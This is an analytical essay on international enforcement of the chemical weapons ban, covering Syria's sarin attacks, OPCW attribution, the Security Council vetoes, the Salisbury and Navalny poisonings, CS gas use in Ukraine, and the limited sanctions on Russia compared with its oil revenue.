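Syria may not have needed to hide much. In July 2026, its new government announced the arrest of Ahmad Habib Ali, a colonel whom it accuses of overseeing sarin production. According to The Media Line's *Syria Arrests Former Officer Accused of Overseeing Production of Sarin Bombs*, investigators believe that he supervised the making of about 20 aerial bombs, each holding roughly 250 kilograms of sarin, and that the air force used them between 2013 and 2017. That is about 5 tonnes of sarin, or about 0.4% by weight of what Syria declared. No court has tested this claim yet, but if it is roughly right, a government could surrender more than 99% of its stock and keep enough for years of attacks.

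In 2014 the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether attackers had used chemical weapons. *The EU’s chemical weapons sanctions regime*, published by the EU Institute for Security Studies, reports that the mission looked into more than 80 allegations and found at least 38 cases of use. The mission had no authority to name the attackers.

### The joint investigation and the vetoes

The Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW. Russia voted for it. Over the next two years its investigators attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group, and couldn't reach a firm conclusion on the other attacks they examined.

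Russia stopped cooperating once the findings began to have consequences. In February 2017, Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on people and organisations linked to the attacks, but Russia and China vetoed them. In October and November, Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the investigation, which then ended. The table lists the main votes on Syria, including two later ones in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where no state has a veto.

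| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Security Council | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13 | 2 | 0 | Russia and China vetoed |
| February 2017 | Security Council | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks | 9 | 3 | 3 | Russia and China vetoed |
| April 2017 | Security Council | Condemn the Khan Shaykhun attack and demand cooperation | 10 | 2 | 3 | Russia vetoed |
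| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint investigation by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russia vetoed |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russia vetoed |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russia vetoed |
| April 2018 | Security Council | Create a new investigation | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russia vetoed |
| June 2018 | OPCW Conference | Let the OPCW name perpetrators | 82 or 84 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
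| April 2021 | OPCW Conference | Suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |

Each of the Security Council drafts had at least the nine votes it needed and failed only because it was vetoed. China vetoed the court referral and the sanctions but abstained on the other five drafts. It seems to have cared more about preventing coercion than about protecting Assad from investigators.

Russia argued that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that other people collected. The first point was true, since the town was too dangerous to visit. But the investigators also had chemical evidence that didn't depend much on witnesses. During the incomplete disarmament of 2013–14, the OPCW had sampled a precursor from Syria's stockpile before it was destroyed. Impurities in the sarin used in 2017 matched those in the precursor, which helped to identify the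 culprit.

In early 2018, Anthony and Hart concluded in *Strengthening Ban on Chemical Weapons* that enforcement against Syria depended on Russia's acquiescence. Their explanation does not involve the cost of lost trade. Russia had been fighting on Assad's side since 2015, and a finding that he had gassed civilians would have embarrassed Russia as well as Assad.

### The air strikes of 2017 and 2018

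Three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, without waiting for investigators, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the Syrian aircraft had flown. The base was back in use almost immediately, and chemical attacks continued. The OPCW later found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018.

On 7 April 2018, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town in Ghouta. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. This strike was larger than the previous one, and OPCW investigators haven't attributed any later chemical attack to Assad's forces, although the United States accused his forces of using chlorine again in May 2019.

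The second strike may have deterred Assad, but he also had less use for gas by then. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave the day after the gas attack, and his army retook most of southern Syria that summer. Such strikes are also a weak punishment, because Assad had already gained the town when the missiles landed, and it was worth much more to him than the research centre and storage buildings he lost.

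EUISS also objects that a strike by one country suggests that only that country cares about chemical weapons, and that striking before the fact-finding mission had reported made it easier for others to claim that rebels had staged the attacks. Former OPCW inspectors later disputed the organisation's conclusions on Douma, and Russia used their criticisms to support its claim that the attack was staged. The OPCW didn't formally attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023, nearly five years after the missile strikes. An independent finding may take years, so governments that want to punish an attack quickly have to act on their own intelligence.

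### How the OPCW names a perpetrator

After the joint investigation ended, Britain asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference and proposed that the organisation identify attackers itself. EUISS gives the vote as 84 to 24 with 26 abstentions, while news reports at the time gave 82 votes in favour. The proposal easily passed the two-thirds threshold on either count. EUISS quotes an expert who said the OPCW had never made such a radical change by majority vote.

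The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't mention any power to attribute attacks, and Russia and Iran object to attribution on that ground. According to Masterson, Russia called the new team illegitimate and opposed the OPCW budget that paid for it. But the treaty requires the Conference to take measures to ensure compliance, which it could hardly do without knowing who had broken the rules.

The new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) can investigate an incident in Syria only after the fact-finding mission has established that someone used a toxic chemical. It gathers witness statements, medical records, munition fragments, satellite images and information from governments, and has laboratories analyse samples. It then lists the ways the attack could have happened, including the possibility that rebels staged it, and checks each against the evidence.

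Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* gives the team's standard of proof as "reasonable grounds to believe". This roughly means having enough reliable and consistent information for a careful person to reach the team's conclusion. UN commissions of inquiry often use the same standard, which is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require.

The lower standard allowed the IIT to reach findings even though Assad's government refused to let it visit the sites or question Syrian officers. If the team had needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, Syria could have prevented any finding by denying access. But a government that dislikes a finding can point to the lower standard and call the finding unproven.

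The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin on the 24th and the 30th, and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on the 25th. It thought that senior commanders must have ordered such attacks but couldn't establish who they were. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports covering seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. One of the cases was an Islamic State attack with mustard gas.

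### Suspending Syria's rights

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council responded to the Ltamenah report by setting Syria a 90-day deadline, which Syria missed. Syria had to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any chemical weapons it still had, and correct its original declaration.

The decision passed by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions. It needed 28 votes in favor, so it had only one to spare. An abstention in the Council has the same effect as a vote against.

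In the Conference, abstentions help a proposal instead, because only votes for and against count. The 87 states that voted to suspend Syria's rights in April 2021 made up 85% of the yes and no votes but 64% of the 136 states that took part. If abstentions had counted, the motion would have failed, and so would the 2018 proposal to name perpetrators. Many governments that didn't want to take sides publicly let both decisions pass by abstaining.

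Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council, and could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold office in either. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by every duty in the treaty. The suspension came four years after the Ltamenah attacks, and Assad didn't change course. He had less reason to than before, since the suspension did him little harm and a full declaration would have meant admitting guilt.

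### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, and the organisation has kept staff in Syria continuously since late that year. In May 2026 the searchers found munitions that Assad's government had hidden. Syria's envoy to the OPCW said there were more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin.

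In August 2026, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014. However, Defence24 points out that the bombs were empty. Syria's foreign minister said in October that his government had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. He also said land mines, damaged sites and missing records were slowing the search.

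The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July 2026, before Syria had met the original conditions. The 2021 decision had suspended those rights until the OPCW's director-general reported that Syria had completed all the measures demanded of it. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open at the end of June. The Conference had made early restoration possible in November 2025 by authorising the Council to decide on the basis of Syria's progress. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) includes a clause stating that the decision sets no precedent.

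Restoring Syria's vote was probably sensible. The new government hadn't carried out the attacks, and withholding its vote until it answered every question about its predecessor's secrets would have been a poor reward for opening the sites. The no-precedent clause was meant to stop a future violator from demanding its rights back after a partial clean-up, but it may fail because diplomats can still cite the decision as an example.

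The restoration doesn't affect anyone's criminal liability. Syria is holding 18 suspects over the chemical weapons programme, including senior officers. In September its UN ambassador said it was preparing the first court hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*. Abdulghany warns that destroying the weapons will eliminate evidence prosecutors need unless investigators first document the sites and take samples.

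On 3 December 2026, French prosecutors charged Bassam al-Hassan, a former general and adviser to Assad, with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes over the chemical attacks of August 2013. He had been a link between the presidency and the centre that developed the weapons. Lebanon arrested him in November at France's request and extradited him. French courts can hear the case because one of the complainants is a French citizen.

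Assad himself is harder to bring to trial. France's highest court annulled a warrant for him in July 2025 because he was still president, and therefore immune, when magistrates issued it. The magistrates then issued a new one, according to NDTV's *France Issues Third Warrant Against Ousted Syrian Leader Bashar al-Assad*, but Russia says it is protecting him on "humanitarian grounds". The International Criminal Court couldn't act while he ruled, because Syria wasn't a member and Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014.

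### Did the threat of force achieve more than sanctions?

The case that the threat of force made Assad disarm rests mostly on timing. By August 2013, Western sanctions had been hurting Syria's economy for two years without making him give up any chemical weapons. He joined the Chemical Weapons Convention 24 days after the Ghouta attack, while American warships were in position to fire. *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, from Russia's state news agency TASS, credits Russian diplomacy with resolving the crisis. But in two years of war, Russia publicly proposed disarmament only when an American strike looked close.

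The comparison is a little unfair to sanctions, because governments used them for a harder goal than they used the threat of force. Western governments imposed their main sanctions over Assad's repression, and by August 2011 they were calling on him to step down. In 2013 he had to give up only his declared chemical weapons, and any leader will resist losing power much harder than losing one weapon among many. Assad also had Russian and Iranian help in withstanding the sanctions.

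The sanctions Western governments imposed specifically over gas were mostly small. The EU, for example, blacklisted scientists and officers whom the joint investigation had linked to attacks. These people had few assets in Europe, and none of them could have ended the programme. Economic measures may have helped more after 2024, when Syria had a government that wanted them lifted. The OPCW restored Syria's rights a day after President Trump said he would remove it from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

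The threat of force didn't end Syria's use of chemical weapons, but it led to the 2013 deal, which removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Their removal limited what Assad could do later and kept them from the Islamic State, which soon overran much of eastern Syria. No later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta. Critics of the deal point to Syria's incomplete declaration and the renewed attacks, both of which are serious problems.

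The 2013 threat also achieved more than the actual strikes. It came with a demand that Assad could meet and inspectors could at least partly check, and he couldn't know how much damage an American attack would do. The 2017 missile strike punished something already done, and he learned from it that he could survive the response.

The legal objection is harder to answer. The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so Obama's threat was legally doubtful even though he never carried it out. Britain defended the 2018 strikes as humanitarian intervention, meaning force to prevent extreme suffering when the Security Council is blocked. Few governments accept that this is lawful, partly because any state could use the same excuse. If a ban depends on such threats, enforcing it means breaking another rule, and only a few states are strong enough to do that.

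The deal also needed Russia, because Assad relied on Russian weapons and vetoes and could not easily refuse a Russian proposal. Accepting it also let him yield to an ally instead of an enemy. When Russia is the violator, no outside patron can get it to agree.

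## Targeted penalties and continued trade: Russia since 2018

Russia can protect itself without an ally like the one Assad had, because it has its own veto in the Security Council, a large nuclear arsenal, and oil and gas that other countries find hard to replace. Since 2018 other governments have accused it of attacking a former spy in England with a nerve agent, poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny twice, and using gas against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies all of this. The accusers have responded mainly by expelling diplomats and freezing the assets of named people and institutes, measures that don't affect Russia's energy exports.

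### The nerve agent in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent put Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in hospital in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer whom Russia had imprisoned for allegedly spying for Britain. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed, and the British government asked the OPCW to check their result.

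OPCW inspectors took blood from the three patients and samples from contaminated places, and collected portions of the British samples for comparison. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), its laboratories confirmed the identity of the chemical and found it almost free of impurities. The OPCW didn't name a culprit, although EUISS mistakenly reported in 2020 that it had blamed Russia. The purity made attribution harder in one respect, because impurities had helped investigators trace the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria's stockpile, and the Salisbury agent had hardly any to compare.

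That June, Dawn Sturgess and Charles Rowley fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died. The OPCW found the same chemical used in Salisbury in a small bottle from Rowley's house, at a purity of 97–98%. It couldn't tell whether both attacks involved the same batch, because moisture had reached the Salisbury samples and nobody knew what conditions the bottle had been exposed to.

The case against Russia comes from British investigators. In September 2018 Britain charged two men whom the prime minister identified as officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019). Russia denied involvement and said it had no Novichok agents. *Arms Control Today* (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry called the OPCW's report "a continuation of a crude provocation" by British special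 services.

### Navalny's poisonings in 2020 and 2024

Navalny fell ill on a flight to Moscow on 20 August 2020, and after a public outcry the Russian authorities let him go to Berlin for treatment. German officials announced they had unequivocal evidence of a Novichok agent. An OPCW team then watched hospital staff take his blood and urine. Germany limited the team's mission to collecting these samples and gave it no other information, so the team had no basis for naming a culprit.

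The samples showed that Navalny had absorbed a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) describes it as structurally similar to certain Novichok agents that the CWC's members had added to the treaty's list of chemicals in November 2019. The compound itself wasn't on the list, but it is still illegal as a weapon because the CWC defines chemical weapons by their purpose, as Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains. Listing a chemical adds a duty to declare and destroy it.

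The American government blamed Russia for the attack in March 2021. Its intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had carried it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia* (2021).

By then Navalny had returned to Russia and was in prison. He died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024, and Russia attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that samples from Navalny contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs. They reasoned in the FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) that the toxin doesn't occur naturally in Russia, that it fitted his reported symptoms, and that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to poison him in prison.

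The strongest part of this argument is that Navalny was in prison, where few outsiders could have reached him. The toxin's natural origin is weaker evidence of who killed him, because chemists have been able to make epibatidine in a laboratory since the 1990s. The finding also comes from the five governments' own analyses. They informed the OPCW by letter on the day of the announcement, but they didn't explain in their statement how they had obtained the samples.

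The five governments also accused Russia of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers toxins. The convention has no inspectors who could check the accusation.

### Gas in Ukrainian trenches

Ukraine alleges that Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts to drive soldiers into the open, where artillery and other drones can kill them. Most of the gas Ukraine has identified is CS.

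Quell reports in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that by November 2026 Ukraine had counted 14,000 such incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. That total is hard to check. In one month of autumn 2024, Ukraine recorded 323 cases and couldn't identify the chemical in 308 of them, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. Ukraine's army was short hundreds of detectors, which cost at least $100,000 each.

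The attacks may also have become less frequent. Ukraine had counted about 4,600 by November 2024 and recorded another 6,540 in 2025, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Россию уличили в применении слезоточивого газа против украинских военных* (2026). If the counts are comparable, that leaves roughly 3,000 attacks for most of 2026.

In May 2024 the OPCW considered both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated". Its first confirmation concerned a Ukrainian position near the village of Illinka. On 20 September 2024, border guards there heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. One found a silver canister in the trench, noticed a pungent smell, and had watering eyes for about five minutes. Two days later, Ukrainian investigators collected the canister, soil from a dark splatter beside it, and soil from ten metres away as a control.

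An OPCW team came to Ukraine, received the samples, interviewed witnesses, and checked the times and locations recorded in the digital files. Two laboratories independently found CS in the grenade and in the splatter, and one found a trace in the control soil. The OPCW (2024) also confirmed the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample and when. But according to The Moscow Times (2024), it stressed that it hadn't tried to identify the source or origin of the chemical.

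Two more reports followed in 2025. The OPCW (2025) found CS in every grenade from a second investigation. Ukraine (2025) counts seven grenades of the same type across all three reports and claims that Russian factories make them.

Russia's foreign ministry objected that the evidence violated chain-of-custody rules, according to TASS (2024). Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* reports that in 2025 Russia also alleged "discrepancies" in the OPCW's second report and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. The inspectors did receive the Illinka samples from one of the warring parties, after the grenade had lain in the trench for almost two days, but they could check what Ukraine's investigators had done from the moment of collection.

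Ukraine's report of November 2026 provided the missing evidence of a link to Russian forces. Investigators had found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping the grenade at Illinka. They also traced this type of grenade from a Russian state arms factory to a military arsenal and then to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

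Prosecutors then declared the commander of a Russian air assault regiment a suspect. They accuse him of ordering attacks in which his troops dropped at least seven CS grenades between September 2024 and January 2025, according to LB.ua's *Повідомили про підозру полковнику РФ який наказував застосовувати хімічну зброю* (2026). Ukraine was the first country to use a 2018 arrangement that lets a state ask OPCW experts to support its own investigation. Those experts confirmed that Ukraine had collected and preserved the evidence properly, but the conclusion that Russians dropped the grenade is Ukraine's.

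The conclusion is well supported, because a pro-Russian channel had little reason to fake evidence against Russia. One documented incident can't prove that there were 14,000 incidents, but the American, British and Dutch governments have also accused Russia of using chemicals at the front. After the report came out, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

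### Expulsions and the American law of 1991

After the Salisbury attack, at least 28 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats. Britain expelled 23, while the United States expelled 60 and closed the Russian consulate in Seattle. The expulsions disrupted Russian spying with almost no effect on trade. Even so, some friendly governments held back. EUISS notes that Japan chose not to condemn the attack and that New Zealand refused to expel anyone, apparently to protect its relations with Moscow.

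The United States also had to apply its 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons. The law first requires cuts to aid, arms sales, credit and security-related exports. The president must add a second round of penalties three months after determining that a government has used such weapons, unless he can certify that the government has stopped using them, has given reliable assurances that it won't use them again, and will allow inspections or can be checked by other reliable means.

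For the second round, the president has to choose at least three of six measures: opposing loans by international institutions, banning American bank loans to the sanctioned government, banning nearly all exports except food, restricting imports, downgrading diplomatic relations, and suspending landing rights for state-controlled airlines. The import restrictions "may include petroleum", according to the text of the law reproduced by PocketLaw. But the president can waive any sanction except the downgrading of diplomatic relations if he or she certifies that the waiver is essential to national security.

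In August 2018, five months after the Salisbury attack, the US secretary of state determined that Russia was responsible. The first round of sanctions followed that month, with waivers for civil aviation safety, space cooperation and many commercial sales. Lawyers warned in *State Department Announces New Sanctions on Russia* (2018) that the second round could stop Russia from doing business with the United States.

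It did not do so. Trump imposed the second round in August 2019, nine months late, after pressure from both parties in Congress, according to Akin Gump's *Second Round of U.S. Sanctions on Russia* (2019). The table below is based on the official notice, the U.S. State Department's *Imposition of Additional Sanctions on Russia* (2019).

| Sanction chosen from the law | What was left after the waivers |
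|---|---|
| Oppose all loans to Russia by international financial institutions | The whole sanction |
| Ban American banks from lending to the Russian government, except for food | A ban on loans in currencies other than the rouble and on buying such bonds when Russia first issued them |
| Ban all exports to Russia except food and farm products | A policy of normally refusing state-owned or state-funded enterprises goods that could help make chemical or biological weapons |

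The first of these sanctions remained in full force but had little effect, because the World Bank had approved no new loans to Russia since 2014. American banks could still buy existing Russian government bonds from other investors and lend to Russian state-owned companies. The State Department nevertheless claimed that the measures could cost Russia access to billions of dollars of business.

After Navalny's poisoning in 2020, the United States went through the same procedure. Its second round, announced a year after he fell ill, banned imports of certain Russian firearms and tightened controls on exports related to nuclear technology and missiles. The United States also sanctioned research institutes and officials, including the head of the FSB. In both cases the law allowed the president to restrict imports of Russian oil, but the United States kept buying it until March 2022, when it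 banned those imports over the invasion of Ukraine.

In May 2024 the State Department determined that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW's confirmed findings concern CS, so this accusation rests on American evidence. The department responded by restricting arms sales and related financing, and in November the government added export controls on nine chemicals used to make chloropicrin and riot control agents. By then very little trade was left to restrict, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) estimates that these controls would produce ten extra licence applications a year.

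### European and British blacklists

The EU created its chemical weapons sanctions regime in October 2018, with a separate list for people and organisations from any country, instead of adding the new penalties to its existing sanctions on Russia. EUISS explains that this let the EU punish Russians without directly blaming the Kremlin, which preserved agreement between members that wanted tougher sanctions on Russia and members that didn't.

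In October 2026, 24 of the 31 people and four of the six organisations on the EU's chemical weapons sanctions list were Russian, according to Infobae (2026). The others were linked to Assad's chemical programme. Four of the Russians were listed for the Salisbury attack, 14 for the 2020 attack on Navalny, and six, added in July 2026, for their links to epibatidine. These account for all 24, so the EU has not used this list to sanction any individual for the use of CS gas in Ukraine. It has listed the Russian army's chemical defence troops for using CS there, along with two centres under their command. The EU may have listed some of the officers involved under its other Russian sanctions.

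Some of the people on the list are powerful, including the heads of the FSB and the GRU and Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Putin's administration. They face asset freezes and travel bans, which don't stop European companies from buying Russian gas. These penalties may be unpleasant for an official who owns a home in Italy, but they probably mean little to a military chemist who never expected to leave Russia.

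The five-year extension of October 2026 applies only to the regime's legal framework. The listings need renewal in October 2027, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The extension means governments don't have to argue every year or so over whether to keep the regime, but a member that wants to protect someone on the list can still object when the listings come up for renewal.

In July 2025 Britain added two Russian officials and one organisation to its own sanctions list over the use of gas in Ukraine. A year later it added seven people and two scientific institutes that it accuses of helping to develop epibatidine and Novichok weapons, according to ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons used on Navalny* (2026).

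### Fuel sales in October 2026

The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a European research organisation, estimates that Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels in the month the EU extended its regime, the most since December 2022 (as reported by Sharma, 2026). China bought €10.7 billion of Russian fuel that month and India €6.4 billion, both records in data that start in January 2022. The EU was the third-largest buyer overall and remained the largest buyer of Russia's pipeline gas and liquefied natural gas.

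Russia's revenue in October was about €23.4 billion, of which China provided around 46% and India 27%. Neither country has joined the Western sanctions.

Most of the recent increase came from higher prices. Revenue rose 14% from September, while export volumes hardly changed. War in the Middle East had pushed up global energy prices, and Russia's main grade of crude oil averaged $101.70 a barrel.

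### What the chemical violations cost Russia

The chemical weapons sanctions never covered fuel, so these sales don't show that the sanctions failed. Western governments imposed the broad sanctions since 2022 because Russia had invaded Ukraine, so those shouldn't be counted as a penalty for chemical weapons. They froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and the EU banned most Russian oil. They would surely have done so even if no Russian had ever used a nerve agent.

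The years between the Salisbury poisoning and the invasion of Ukraine are a better guide to the penalties Russia faces for using chemical weapons. In that period, Western governments expelled diplomats, blacklisted officials and restricted a narrow range of finance and exports. Germany had treated Navalny and asked the OPCW to confirm the poisoning, yet it let work continue on Nord Stream 2, a pipeline that would bring it more Russian gas. Builders finished the pipeline in September 2021, and Germany suspended the approval process in February 2022, just before the invasion.

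This fits the second premise of the argument for protection, that punishing important violators costs more. The earlier test for telling economic importance from strategic usefulness also applies here. Governments that needed Iraq's help against Iran avoided condemning it, whereas Western governments condemned Russia loudly but took only measures that cost them little. Fear of losing trade seems to explain this better than hope of Russian help.

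But the cost of losing Russian trade can't fully explain why penalties for the nerve agent attacks in Salisbury and on Navalny were limited, because that cost was at least as high in early 2022, when energy was already expensive. Western governments accepted much larger losses then because they thought an invasion of Europe's second-largest country was worth resisting. The nerve agent attacks had killed one person. As with Iraq in 1988 and 1990, governments cared more about the conquest of territory than about the use of a banned weapon.

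The invasion sanctions also make chemical attacks harder to deter, because a government already under heavy sanctions for a war has less to lose by breaking another rule while fighting it. The ten expected licence applications are an extreme example. The West could still impose further penalties, such as a European ban on the remaining imports of Russian natural gas, explicitly linked to chemical weapons, but it is running out of cheaper options.

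The chemical sanctions could matter more after the war. If a peace deal led the United States to lift its other sanctions, those under the 1991 law would remain until the president could certify that Russia had given assurances, was not preparing to use chemical weapons, allowed inspections or could be verified by other means, and was compensating the victims. Russia is unlikely to compensate people it denies having poisoned. A president who wanted to improve relations could use the waiver instead.

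### Rosneft and Lukoil in late 2025

Two later decisions about Russian oil show more clearly what it costs to punish a major supplier, though both concerned the war in Ukraine rather than chemical weapons. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, which supplied around 60% of India's Russian crude. Foreign refiners that kept buying from them risked losing access to American banks.

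India's imports of Russian crude fell by 29% between November and December, according to the Centre's data reported in *India slips to third among Russian oil buyers* (Mathur, 2026). Reliance Industries, a private company with extensive foreign business, cut its purchases by 49%, while India's state-run refineries cut theirs by only 15%. The difference suggests that secondary sanctions have more effect on companies that depend on foreign markets and banks.

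Russia's total fossil fuel revenue fell by only 2% that month, despite the large drop in India's purchases. Its crude revenue fell by 12%, but its revenue from liquefied natural gas rose by 13% as France and Spain bought more. One month is too short to judge the sanctions, especially since India's purchases could have fallen further.

The sanctions also cost the United States little, because oil was plentiful, at a little over $60 a barrel, and Indian refiners had to do most of the work of finding other suppliers. The cost was low even though Russia was one of the world's largest oil exporters, whereas the second premise treats the cost of punishment as depending mainly on the violator's importance.

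### The Hormuz waivers of 2026

That cost rose sharply in 2026. War with Iran disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet from the Persian Gulf, and cut seaborne oil flows by more than 10 million barrels a day. That loss was roughly twice Russia's crude exports, which are about 5 million barrels a day.

In March the US Treasury began to waive sanctions on Russian oil that was already at sea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 15 April that he wouldn't renew the waiver, but his department renewed it three days later. He ruled out another renewal on 24 April, then reversed himself in May after oil prices rose (The Maritime Executive, *Treasury Reverses Course and Waives Sanctions on Russian Oil for Third Time*). The May waiver lasted until 17 June and covered only oil that ships had loaded by 17 April (gCaptain, 2026).

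Bessent argued that the waivers would help poor countries obtain oil and leave less discounted Russian crude for China to stockpile. The timing of the waivers makes high oil prices the most likely explanation, particularly since Bessent changed course twice as the supply crisis continued. The Trump administration may have had other reasons to be lenient towards Russia.

The waivers support the second premise more strongly than the Rosneft and Lukoil sanctions do. Russia's oil had become much harder to replace since October 2025, even though Russia hadn't become a larger producer. In the earlier inequality, the cost of lost trade (C) had risen, while the expected benefit of the sanctions (pB) had probably stayed about the same.

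However, the price shock led the United States to suspend only part of its sanctions. The May waiver didn't authorise purchases of newly loaded Russian oil. It covered the same cargoes as the April waiver, so it added no new Russian supply, as an analyst quoted by The Maritime Executive pointed out.

The table compares Russia's fuel sales after the Rosneft and Lukoil sanctions with its sales in October 2026. The figures come from Mathur and Sharma, except China's December total, which is calculated from its crude purchases and crude's share of that total.

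| | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's fossil fuel revenue per day | €500 million | €754 million |
| Russia's crude oil revenue per day | €198 million | €449 million |
| China's purchases in the month | About €6.0 billion | €10.7 billion |
| India's purchases in the month | €2.3 billion | €6.4 billion |

Higher prices can account for much of the increase. The Centre estimates that they added $35.9 billion to Russia's seaborne export revenue in the first six months of the war with Iran. The May waiver can't explain October's sales, because it covered only old cargoes and had expired months earlier.

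In 1990, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours replaced most of the oil lost through the embargo on Iraq. In 2026, those same Gulf states held much of the world's spare production capacity, but the disruption at Hormuz kept their oil from the market when buyers needed an alternative to Russia's.

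## Norm pressure: condemnation, exclusion and stigma

Governments can use norm pressure even against a state whose trade they can't give up, because it does them very little harm. In 2026, for example, high oil prices made it more expensive to sanction Russia but not to condemn it. It is less clear that norm pressure changes what the violator does.

In the earlier inequality, a violator yields if S(1 − d), the cost of sanctions after trade diversion, is more than V, the value of the violation. Norm pressure adds a cost, N:

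S(1 − d) + N > V

If nobody dares to impose sanctions (S = 0), norm pressure (N) alone must exceed the gain from a violation (V) to deter it. If N is 2, it will deter a government that would gain 1 from using gas, but not one that is losing a war and thinks gas is worth 5. This could explain why most governments never use gas and why condemnation so rarely stops one that has started.

### How a norm can restrain a government

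Some governments never weigh N against V, because their officials have internalised the rule and don't treat gas as an option. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how norms become internalised. Campaigners first persuade a few governments. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, many others follow in a "cascade", largely for the sake of their reputation. Finally, people take the norm for granted.

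A leader without such scruples may still face opposition at home. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gassing German cities, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against it, mainly because Germany would retaliate. Churchill grumbled that he couldn't "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

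Public opposition may be weaker than it looks. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (2022), Blair, Chu and Schwartz gave two groups of Americans the same list of statements, except that one group's list also included support for using chemical weapons. They asked only how many statements each person agreed with, so nobody had to reveal an unpopular view. They then compared the difference between the groups' averages with the answers to a direct question, and estimated that 10 to 17% of Americans hid their support when asked directly. These people help uphold the norm as long as they expect others to disapprove of their view, but they could change sides quickly.

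### Where the taboo came from

Gas killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1% of the military dead. Artillery killed far more, yet states outlawed gas but not artillery. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traces the taboo to a series of partly accidental events. He doesn't think the cruelty of gas or its military shortcomings are enough to explain it.

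The delegates who renounced gas weapons at The Hague in 1899 thought they were conceding little, because such weapons hardly existed. But because of their declaration, gas, unlike most new weapons, already had a bad name when armies first used it. After the First World War, American chemical companies and the army's gas service exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This helped convince the public that gas could wipe out whole cities, which made a ban more popular.

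Price also connects the taboo to European ideas about civilisation. Governments saw gas as a weapon that civilised states didn't use on each other, so its use against Ethiopians alarmed them less than an attack in Europe would have. This is another possible reason for the League's weak response in 1936, unrelated to Italy's trade or its help against Germany.

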